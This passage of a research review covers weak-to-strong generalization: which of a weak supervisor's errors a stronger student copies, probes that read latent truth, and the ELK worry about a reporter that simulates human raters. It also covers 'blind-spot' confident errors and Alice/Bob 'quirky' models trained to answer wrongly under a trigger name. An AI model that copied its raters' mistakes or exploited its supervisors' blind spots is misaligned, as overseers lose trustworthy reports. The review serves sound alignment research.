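Odds of a million to one in favour of the target (a natural log of 13.8) would disappear after about 23 questions. Real students see thousands of labels and still don't reproduce many of the errors. Gradient descent is not an ideal reasoner, but the calculation suggests that a small model's mistakes are far harder for the student to express than the target is. The negation rule is much simpler, so this difficulty would not keep the student from learning it.

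### Is the target still in the activations?

Burns and colleagues tested this on a subset of the language tasks. They used correct labels to fit linear probes to the strong model's final activations before and after fine-tuning it on weak labels.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

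Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the target easier to read from the activations. Probe accuracy rose from 72% on the base model to 78%, closing 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning (82%). The probe was also noticeably more accurate than plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, so the student's answers did not use all the information in its final activations, and at least some of its errors arose in the readout. Burns and colleagues compare this with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models trained on biased data gave heavily biased answers but still had good linear representations of the intended concept.

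Both probes learned from correct labels, so the six-point improvement must come from a change in the activations. But the model may not have learned more about the target. A base model's final activations are used to predict the next word, and the answer to a yes/no question may be easier to find in an earlier layer. Fine-tuning may only have carried that answer forward to the last layer. Probing every layer of the base model would help settle this.

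These are also averages over all test questions, so they don't measure how often a probe copies the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor was right on 70 of every 100 questions. A probe with 78% accuracy could be right on all 70 of those and on only 8 of the other 30, which would correct 27% of the supervisor's errors. It could also be right on all 30 and make all its mistakes on questions the supervisor got right.

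The probe's training labels were also correct everywhere, including on the supervisor's errors. A probe trained without correctly labeled examples of those errors can behave very differently, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. The 78% result still establishes that a linear probe with enough trusted labels can extract more information from a weakly supervised student than its answers reveal.

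The remaining four points might reflect damage from the weak labels, or they might arise because full fine-tuning can adjust every layer, which a linear probe cannot. A probe on the model fine-tuned on correct labels would be a fairer comparison for the 78%.

### Representations before the weak labels

If success depends on what the student already represents, improving its representations should help even when the labels stay the same. Burns and colleagues tested this in reward modelling. Before training the student on preferences, they trained it to predict the next word in the conversations and answers from the preference data. They included even the answers people had ranked worst, and didn't indicate which ones people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. When they also used correct labels to choose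 the best point to stop training, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

However, the extra text could also have helped by showing the student what good answers look like, since it included answers from people or stronger models that a weak supervisor could not have produced. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the test with answers from weaker models only.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the role of pretraining on a larger scale in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained each of 471 pretraining checkpoints from two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, on preference labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154, failed to outperform the model that supplied the labels. Later ones outperformed it, and their accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated.

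Linear probe accuracy on each checkpoint predicted its performance as a student better than its pretraining loss did. For Pythia on harmlessness preferences, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation. This is not very surprising, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on fixed activations. If training on correct labels doesn't produce a good linear classifier, training on weak labels is unlikely to produce one either. The result still shows that the representation develops during pretraining and that training on weak labels can then make use of it.

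Their mathematical analysis gives a reason for this. In a simplified model of a difficult task, a student that starts from random weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the target moves towards it despite the supervisor's errors, but stops at a distance that depends partly on the supervisor's bias. This would explain why accuracy levels off.

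### Replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other 4, all the models were nearly perfect, so there was no performance gap for the student to close. The finding therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or on a supervisor from the same family as the student.

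The group also fitted probes to the middle-layer activations of the unmodified Llama model, using only the weak labels. These probes did worse than fine-tuning on most datasets, sometimes much worse, but occasionally did better. A good representation is not enough by itself, because a probe is trained on the supervisor's wrong labels along with the correct ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

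EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak supervision may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. In many cases the students still scored below the ceiling, possibly because the ceiling model, which is trained on thousands of correct labels, learned things from them that the base model didn't know. If so, even a perfect elicitation method would leave the PGR below 1.

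### Unfamiliar data

In these experiments, the supervisor learned from the same kind of data that it later labelled, but human experts may have to judge unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. To test this case, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network, and the student was a linear classifier on the fixed activations of DINO, an image model trained without labels. When the student learned from photographs that were blurred or otherwise distorted, it did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 types of distortion.

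The table shows their results for other image sets, with accuracy in percent.

| Images | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, no change in the data | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The average PGR on the three unfamiliar sets was about 2%. The target was easy to read from the activations, but the weak labels failed to single it out. On the animal photographs, a linear classifier trained on correct labels reached 94.8%, while one trained on the supervisor's labels reached 46.8% on the same activations. Combining several supervisors with learned weights raised the average PGR to 16%, which still left most of the gap unrecovered.

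Recovery was more robust on text. With reviews from new customers, plain fine-tuning recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap, depending on the models. For preferences about harmlessness, the student recovered 22% when its supervisor had learned to judge helpfulness and 23% when its supervisor had been trained on harmlessness. But Jeon and colleagues gave the students more training examples in the shifted tests, three times as many in the preference task, so the extra data may have offset a loss caused by the shift.

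### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student can also fail on questions where its supervisor made no clear error for it to copy. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the student is confidently wrong about which of two answers people preferred, while the supervisor is close to undecided. They score each model from 0 to 1 on how strongly it favors the answer people preferred over the other. In their main analysis, a student's error counts if the student scores below 0.25 and the supervisor scores between 0.25 and 0.75. For example, a student score of 0.15 would count if the supervisor scored 0.45, but not if the supervisor also scored 0.15, since both would then be making the same confident mistake.

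Osooli and colleagues call these cases "blind-spot deception", but the measure does not capture intent. They trained the supervisor and the student in four combinations on each of two preference datasets. The table gives the share of the student's errors that fell in the supervisor's blind spots.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
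| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In every comparison between students with the same kind of supervisor, the one trained by reinforcement learning had the larger share. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, because students with more widely spread scores tended to make more blind-spot errors. The standard deviation of scores was about 0.30 for the student with the 45.7% share but only about 0.12 for the student with the 0.2% share, so few of the latter's scores could fall below 0.25. The study covers only eight settings, all with Llama models, and its authors call the results exploratory.

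The possibility is still worrying for anyone who relies on agreement to detect problems. When a supervisor is nearly guessing, its answer can still become a firm label in the training data, and the student may then answer similar questions more confidently than the supervisor did. These experiments do not show whether the student's activations still favoured the better answer. Testing this with a probe would require trusted labels for the questions on which the supervisor is least reliable.

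### Can people's errors be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiment and people supervising a more capable model. First, their student models had little reason to learn what mistakes a small language model makes. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may easily predict human mistakes. They could therefore learn to copy their raters, as the human simulator does, much more readily than these students could learn to copy a small model.

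"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested a case where the supervisor's labels were extremely easy to copy. Every prompt included a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is incorrect", and asked for the student's view, so the student could match the labels by repeating a word. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. The student had the same abilities as before, but it gained almost nothing over its supervisor once copying was easy. The test measured only answers, so the student may still have represented the target internally. Real raters don't write their verdicts in the prompt, so their labels would be at least somewhat harder to predict.

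Goel and colleagues grouped 130 language models by accuracy and compared the mistakes of models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. In their training experiments, students gained less when their errors overlapped more with the supervisor's. These results are compatible with the finding that larger students resist a small supervisor's errors, since that finding concerns models of very different ability. But they suggest indirectly that the resistance could weaken if the supervisor's mistakes came to resemble the student's own. Goel and colleagues compared models with each other and not with people, so it remains uncertain how much human errors would have this effect.

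### Did pretraining already contain the answers?

The second difference is the source of the student's ability. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included science questions similar to those in the tests, with answers written by people. The chess data included only games by players above a certain standard. A weak supervisor might therefore only have to elicit good performance that the student had already seen. The data would not contain such human examples of superhuman knowledge, and a model that had worked out this knowledge itself might represent it in a way that is harder to elicit.

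Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet to supervise DINO models, which had never seen a class label in pretraining. AlexNet classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A linear classifier trained on the larger DINO model's activations reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 0.42. With a smaller DINO model, the PGR was 0.58. Weak labels can therefore bring out a distinction that a model has learned without labels.

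However, people can recognise the objects in these photographs, so the test does not cover knowledge that people lack. The experiments by Yao and colleagues don't resolve this either. They show that students need pretraining, but further pretraining gives students both better representations and more examples of human judgement. A stricter test would use a subject where a model had learned something its human supervisors did not know and a program could check the answers.

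## Which of the supervisor's errors a student copies

Students trained on weak labels repeat some of their supervisors' errors and correct others. There are several theories about which errors a student will copy, and the simplest is based only on which functions the student can express.

### A bound based on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that predicts a number and minimises the mean squared difference from its supervisor's labels. They assume that the student can express the target, and that the functions it can express form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The linear probes on a fixed set of activations form such a set. The functions that a whole network can reach through fine-tuning generally do not. Under these assumptions,

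$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

Each error is a mean squared difference from the target, and the disagreement is the mean squared difference between student and supervisor.

For example, take three uncorrelated features of the input, each with a mean square of 1, and describe every function by its weights on them. The mean squared difference between two functions is then the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Suppose the student can use only the first two features.

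| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 |
| Student | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |

The student fits the labels as closely as it can, so it copies the first two weights and drops the third. Its disagreement with the supervisor is 0.5² = 0.25, so its own error is 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.36. The student copies in full the part of the supervisor's error that it can express, which is the weight of 0.4 instead of 1.

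The proof is geometric. The student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains the target, a small step from the student towards the target stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the target and the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem. In the example the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the two sides of the bound are equal.

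Charikar and colleagues trained linear students on artificial data and on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. The students' gains closely matched their disagreement with the supervisor. The original theorem does not cover classification, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy and related losses.

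Disagreement is a good sign only if the student can express the target, at least approximately. If the target in the example had a weight of 0.5 on the third feature, the student would drop that too, and the same disagreement of 0.25 would make the student worse than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues found that disagreement measured a loss instead of a gain when they swapped the strong and weak models. The larger model is not always the stronger one in this sense. When they pretrained a two-layer network and an eight-layer network on very little data, the two-layer network learned better representations.

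A language model can easily detect the word "not", so it can probably express the raters' negation rule exactly. The disagreement could then be zero, in which case the theorem guarantees only that the student will be no worse than its raters.

### Same error rate, different errors

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested how much it matters what a student can express. They took activations from a mid-sized GPT-4-family model on a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier on only the first k activations, and the student was a linear classifier on all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra activations.

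They trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled questions and used the supervisors' answers to label another 13,000. They also made a second set of labels by flipping correct labels at random until the accuracy matched the supervisor's, and a third by adding random flips to the answers of a supervisor with 300 activations.

| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own errors, which the student can reproduce | Little improvement on the supervisor |
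| Random flips, which it cannot predict | Much higher accuracy than the labels |
| Both | About the accuracy of the supervisor before the flips |

The mixed case is the most informative because the same student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, a difference that overall label accuracy could not have predicted.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. The errors were, for example, on random examples, on the longest prompts, or on the examples that a model trained on correct labels got right most confidently. The students' performance varied widely between these sets. They began to copy errors on the longest prompts much sooner than they copied a weak model's errors, and with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. Human raters might have simple biases like the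 one based on prompt length, so students may copy human biases faster than they copy a weak model's errors.

### Choosing a supervisor

If a student drops some errors and copies others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher. In the three-feature example, a supervisor with weights (1, 0.9, 0.9) would have an error of 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, higher than the original supervisor's 0.61. But its student would drop the 0.9 on the third feature, leaving an error of only 0.01, compared with 0.36 for the original supervisor's student.

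Li and Cai prove a general version of this for linear students. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different settings, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The settings differ only in whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. Li and Cai also show that the usual way of combining several supervisors, which gives more weight to those with smaller errors, can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the lowest error the student could reach.

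Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the supervisor is smallest. For one molecular dataset, this rule picked the best of eight students. But calculating a supervisor's error requires correct labels, and anyone who has those could use them to test the students directly.

Li and Cai show that unlabelled data cannot replace correct labels here. They construct two targets that are consistent with the same inputs, supervisors' answers and students. Under one target, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's, and under the other its error is 3 lower. The best weights for mixing the two supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. However, a few trusted labels may be enough to choose between supervisors. The number needed depends on how many differences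 between the candidates remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. There are always fewer of these differences than there are supervisors. These results require the student's predictions to be a linear function of its training labels, so they do not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

### Correction by neighbouring examples

A student may fail to copy an error even when it could express it, because copying it would cause mistakes elsewhere. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with film reviews. The supervisor in their example labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gives no label.

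A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly. A student that represents the meaning of a review may find it harder. Suppose the rule labels a positive review "negative" because it praises an actor's "horrible" villain, but correctly labels paraphrases that call the performance "incredible". If the student treats paraphrases alike, it cannot copy the error without also mislabelling the other paraphrases.

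For reviews of one true class, leaving out a term for unstable predictions, their bound is

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where the error and disagreement are now shares of reviews and α is the supervisor's error rate. The number c measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews. If c is 0.5, for example, a group containing 80% of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. This condition has to hold for every sufficiently large group that the student could consistently get right.

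Disagreement with the labels raises this bound, although it lowered the one from Charikar and colleagues. Their student fits the labels as well as it can, so it disagrees only where it has to. The student here could be any classifier, so it may also disagree with correct labels.

Lang and colleagues estimated c on real film reviews. Their student was a linear classifier on fixed sentence representations. The bounds below come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

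| True class | Supervisor's error | c | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% and 29%, although it was not trained on labels for such reviews.

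*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests where such connections come from. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can recognise, and a hard one, which only the student can. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from those labels. Oh and colleagues illustrate this with images of dogs, where the face is the easy pattern and the tail is the hard one. In their model, the supervisor has to guess when an image shows only the tail, but the student can learn to classify such images correctly if enough training images show both.

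Under the negation rule, raters mislabel "The woman is not alone" but correctly label "There are other people with the woman", which means nearly the same thing. A student that relied entirely on meaning would have difficulty giving the two sentences different labels. But a pretrained language model also represents wording, so it can separate them using the word "not".

### Limits on training

Even an error that a student can express takes time to learn. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study networks with two layers, of which only the second is trained. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse the same kind of network in more detail. The student and supervisor differ only in width, and the student learns each component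 of the supervisor's function at a different speed. After training for time t, it has learned a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of a component with speed ψ.

Suppose the target has a weight of 1 on a fast component with ψ = 1. The supervisor gets this weight right but adds an error of 0.5 on a slow component with ψ = 0.01, so its squared error is 0.25. At t = 5 the student has learned 99.3% of the fast component and 4.9% of the slow one, so its squared error is about 0.0006. If training never stopped, the student would learn both components fully and its squared error would rise to 0.25.

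This example is optimistic because it assumes that the supervisor represents the target's component perfectly. When a supervisor's limited width also distorts that component, stopping early helps less. Oliveira and Paquette find that, with the target scaled to size 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's cannot fall below 0.01. A student can approach this limit on some simple targets, though the proof assumes that random networks behave like a simpler Gaussian model. Simulations support that assumption but do not prove it. A target with several components may have no single stopping time that suits all of them.

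Stopping training early preserves the target only if the student learns the target faster than the error. The length experiment suggests that the student may learn a simple bias faster than the target.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a related effect in linear regression trained one example at a time. The random order of the examples leaves noise in the supervisor's weights, and the student filters out some of it. This explains how a student can improve on a noisy supervisor, but not how it could correct a supervisor that consistently follows a wrong rule.

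Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect to stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor, trained until it fits every label. The student can still outperform the supervisor if the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large. With too few labels, it learns too little of the target. With as many labels as parameters, they determine every weight of a linear student, so it must equal its supervisor. Between these extremes, the labels fix only some combinations of the weights, and these may carry more of the target than of the supervisor's noise. The useful range depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, and it can split into two separate intervals.

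Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. More feedback may therefore make it easier for a model to copy its raters, although it helps the model recover the target when the errors are purely random.

### Building on pretrained features

Most of these theories keep the student's representations fixed, but *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) lets training change them. In its model, the reward for an answer is a sum of scores for separate tasks, and each score depends on a single direction in the d-dimensional input. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a smaller space of s dimensions but has not found it. Training on the weak labels for one task then finds that task's direction in roughly s^{3/2} steps, ignoring constants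 and logarithms. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 steps, whereas a learner without this pretraining would need at least about 10,000 examples.

This theorem formalizes the idea that weak feedback brings out something the model already partly represents. But it assumes that the supervisor already points almost exactly in the right direction, and the student's guaranteed accuracy is limited by the supervisor's. It does not cover a supervisor that consistently points in a wrong direction within the same space, which might lead the student to the wrong feature just as efficiently.

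Awano and Suzuki also prove that, under certain conditions, this training preserves the features for other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores can destroy features similar to the one being trained. But the two students in their comparison also train on different inputs. The weakly supervised student's examples are concentrated in the relevant space, while the other student's are spread evenly in all directions, so weak labels alone may not preserve a model's other features better than correct scores do.

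### Spurious correlations

A supervisor may rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. In photographs, cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak supervisor may judge the animal partly by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse what a student learns from such a supervisor. They call examples that break the usual pattern, such as cows in deserts, the minority group.

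Whether the student outperforms its supervisor depends on the share of minority examples in the dataset that trained the supervisor and in the dataset that the supervisor labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the theory predicts that the student will outperform its supervisor given enough labels. If they differ, the student may not do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

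Balancing the student's data can therefore reduce its gain over the supervisor. Suppose 10% of the supervisor's training images were minority examples, such as cows in deserts. If the student's share is 50%, it sees more of these images, but the labels still come from a supervisor that saw few of them. The theory predicts a smaller gain than with a 10% share, though the student's own accuracy need not fall.

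In the theory, both models can represent the target perfectly, and all errors come from limited or noisy data. Raters who consistently follow the negation rule are a different case, because more examples would not correct their errors. The theory's predictions held in experiments with real images, including Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most water birds appear against water.

To help when the shares differ, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority, and it improved results consistently across ten pairs of models. But it relies on the student being less confident when it is wrong. A student that had fully adopted its raters' rule could be just as confident when repeating their errors.

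### Does training favour a human simulator?

These theories also bear on Christiano and colleagues' concern that a reporter trained on human answers will predict what people believe instead of translating what the model represents. They assume that predicting people's beliefs fits the labels at least as well as translating, that it is simpler to learn, and that a capable model can already predict people well.

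The premise about fit is nearly true by definition, because only the simulator matches the labels where people are wrong. The simulator loses this advantage if the training set includes only questions that people get right, as Christiano and colleagues intend. Both candidates then fit the labels equally well, so something other than the labels must determine which one the student learns. But it is hard to guarantee that the training set contains no errors, because people may be confident but wrong about a case in which someone has tampered with the camera.

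Even when the simulator fits the labels better, training may not find it. A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a LessWrong post, objects to the assumption that a model will learn to exploit every flaw in its rewards. Rewards strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded answer. If a model answers honestly from the start and people reward most of its answers, training might reinforce honesty despite some wrong rewards. The early-stopping results partly support this, since those students also finish training without fitting the labels as well as they could. But students still copied the length rule quickly, so this protection is unreliable when the error is easy to find.

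How much could better fit outweigh a difference in simplicity? Suppose people are wrong on 1% of 10,000 training questions, and an ideal reasoner compares a simulator that predicts every label with a translator that treats the errors as random. The simulator's advantage is

$$10{,}000 \times (-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01) \approx 808 \text{ bits}.$$

The reasoner would prefer the simulator only if its description were at most about 808 bits (roughly 100 characters of text) longer than the translator's. The negation rule could easily fit within this limit, but a detailed model of how people interpret camera footage could do so only if the network already contained one. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows why the other two premises matter so much.

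The simulator may be simpler than the direct translator because human judgement may be less complicated than everything an advanced model represents. A direct translator has to find the facts that people care about among concepts they may not share. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposed solutions, considers the case where the simulator is much simpler and faster. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend more strongly on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state only as a source of randomness to choose among situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

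In other cases, translation may be simpler than simulation. If the model already represents "the diamond is in the vault" along a single direction, a translator only has to read it, while a simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the footage. A LessWrong post on weak-to-strong generalization from November 2025 compares imitation to running an old video game on a modern computer, where exact emulation takes far more computing power than the original console had. A student may likewise need to be much stronger than its supervisor to copy it exactly. But the post also predicts that students will eventually become imitators as the gap in ability and the amount of data grow. A student can also copy some errors without emulating the supervisor, because checking for the word "not" is simpler than judging entailment.

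The third premise could make even a complicated simulator easy to learn. If a network already predicts people's mistakes after pretraining, further training only has to connect this prediction to the output. The calculation above would then count only the connection against the reasoner, not the whole model of human judgement.

However, predicting what people write is different from predicting how particular raters will judge unfamiliar cases. A model trained on human writing may also have learned the truth about many of the same questions, which would make the direct translator easy to learn too. The third premise therefore favours the simulator only if the model's predictions of its raters are more reliable or more accessible than its representation of the target.

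The experiments that use weak models as supervisors provide little evidence about which errors a student copies, because pretraining gave the students little incentive to learn a small model's mistakes. The LessWrong post suggests that a student would copy its supervisor more readily if its pretraining data had included many of the supervisor's outputs. Researchers could test this by pretraining two otherwise identical students, one with those outputs and one without, then training both on the same weak labels.

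Christiano and colleagues keep the predictor separate from the reporter, so the predictor may still represent the target even if training produces a simulator. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate them, so learning to predict the raters could also change the activations that represented the target.

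## What probes find in models trained to make systematic errors

Fine-tuning on wrong labels can change every layer of a network, so it might damage the representation of the target as well as the answers. Mallen and colleagues tested this by training models to make known mistakes and then probing them. Their "quirky" models learn to answer correctly when one name appears in the prompt and wrongly when another does.

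### Alice and Bob

The study uses 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. The training label is correct if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a plausible but wrong rule if it contains the name Bob. The table shows six of these rules.

| Question | Bob's label is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Does the premise imply the hypothesis? | the hypothesis contains no negation word |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | the city lies east of Greenwich |
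| Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this product review positive? | it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Did this author write this book? | the author's first name is right |
| Is this sum correct? | the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset. Each of the 96 resulting models learned both Alice's and Bob's answers in the same training run.

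Probes could still decode the truth when the models answered as Bob. On the hardest quarter of the questions, probes trained on final-layer activations with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862 for Bob's prompts and 0.867 for Alice's.

A more useful test fits the probe on Alice's prompts and applies it to Bob's, because people overseeing a real model would not have correct labels for the cases where it errs. The probe mostly tracked the truth, though like the probes on Jayabahu's ally trials, it could instead have tracked the answer the model was about to give. The best method runs each question through the model twice, once with each possible answer attached, and fits a linear probe to both sets of activations. It recovered 89% of the gap (an AUROC of about 0.85). When fitted only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% (an AUROC of 0.79). Recovery tended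 to be higher in more capable models.

Bob's arithmetic rule depends on the truth. To accept 817 as the answer to 412 + 305, a model has to work out, at least roughly, that the sum is 717. The negation rule requires no such step, yet when fitted on all of Alice's questions, the best method recovered 98% of the gap under that rule, compared with between 71% and 94% on the five arithmetic datasets. This may be because the model still had to judge entailment when given Alice's prompts.

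Probes fitted to Bob's labels on his own prompts also predicted his labels on Alice's prompts, so both answers seem to be readable whichever name the prompt contains. These results do not fit the "chameleon" hypothesis, under which the model represents only the truth, or some typical view, in every context. The transfer is unsurprising for several datasets, because Bob's answer is a simple property of the question.

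### Layers, training methods and unlabelled data

The layer affected whether a probe tracked the truth or Bob's answers. Early layers carried little information about either. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed, while those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Jayabahu's ally-trial probes depended on the layer in a similar way.

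Without correct labels for Bob's prompts, nobody can simply pick the layer that works best on them. Mallen and colleagues therefore use a rule that requires only the familiar prompts. They find the highest AUROC that any layer reaches there, and choose the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of that score's margin above 0.5. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, they take the first one that reaches

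$$0.5 + 0.95 \times (0.90 - 0.5) = 0.88.$$

Most of the experiments used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small, restricted correction to them. Such a light change might leave the model's representation of the truth intact where ordinary training would not. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, made the truth somewhat harder to recover but did not remove it. Average recovery from easy Alice questions to hard Bob questions fell only from 56% to 53%, while the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%.

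Two unsupervised probes did worse when fitted on more data. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy prompts. It recovered only 15% when fitted on all the prompts, including Bob's, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". A related clustering method fell from 54% to 36%. One possible reason is that Bob's answers are also consistent under negation, so consistency alone cannot distinguish them from the truth.

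Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's prompts without deciding which answers were right. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy prompts, then measured how unusual the outputs were for each new prompt. The best version distinguished Bob's hard prompts from Alice's hard prompts with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on datasets where the model behaved similarly for both names, which suggests that it was not just detecting the word "Bob".

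There is less evidence that the models used the information the probes detected. The researchers reflected the activations along a probe's direction, so that "true" became "false" and vice versa. Doing this in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best, changed the model's answers relatively little. The intervention itself may have disrupted later layers, so the result is hard to interpret.

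### The same test in a recurrent network

All of these models were transformers, which can access every earlier word of the input. A recurrent network instead compresses the input into a fixed-size state, so it might discard an answer that it will not output. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a 2.8-billion-parameter recurrent network, and a similarly sized transformer pretrained on the same text.

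The truth was at least as easy to recover from Mamba as from the transformer. Probes based on the difference between the average activations for true and false cases, fitted on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, had an AUROC of 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer. Ordinary linear probes scored 0.76 and 0.69.

The probes did worse in some cases than the averages suggest. On squaring problems, Mamba's own answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.77, but probes fitted on her easy questions averaged only 0.50 on Bob's hard ones. The transformer showed nearly the same pattern. The models may not have represented the correct answer on Bob's prompts, or the probes may have failed to generalise from small numbers to large ones. Fitting new probes with correct labels on Bob's prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

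### Training without Alice

Alice's examples are also the experiment's main limitation. Fine-tuning taught each model to make Bob's errors, but also to answer the same kind of question correctly for Alice, so training still favored computing the truth. The model may also have learned some of the truth from her labels. Training on corrupted feedback often doesn't favor computing the truth, for example when all the labels follow the negation rule. Fine-tuning the same models on Bob's labels alone would show how much the result depends on Alice's examples.

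Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested training that lacked this reason, on a different task: judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The starting point was the pretrained model OLMo 2 7B. Every version of the model trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and most versions also trained on 1,994 judgements of news texts. These judgements differed in their labels:

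- Correct labels named the true author type.
- Stereotyped labels called the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts "AI". They agreed with the truth 50% of the time, so distinguishing people from AI did not help the model predict them.
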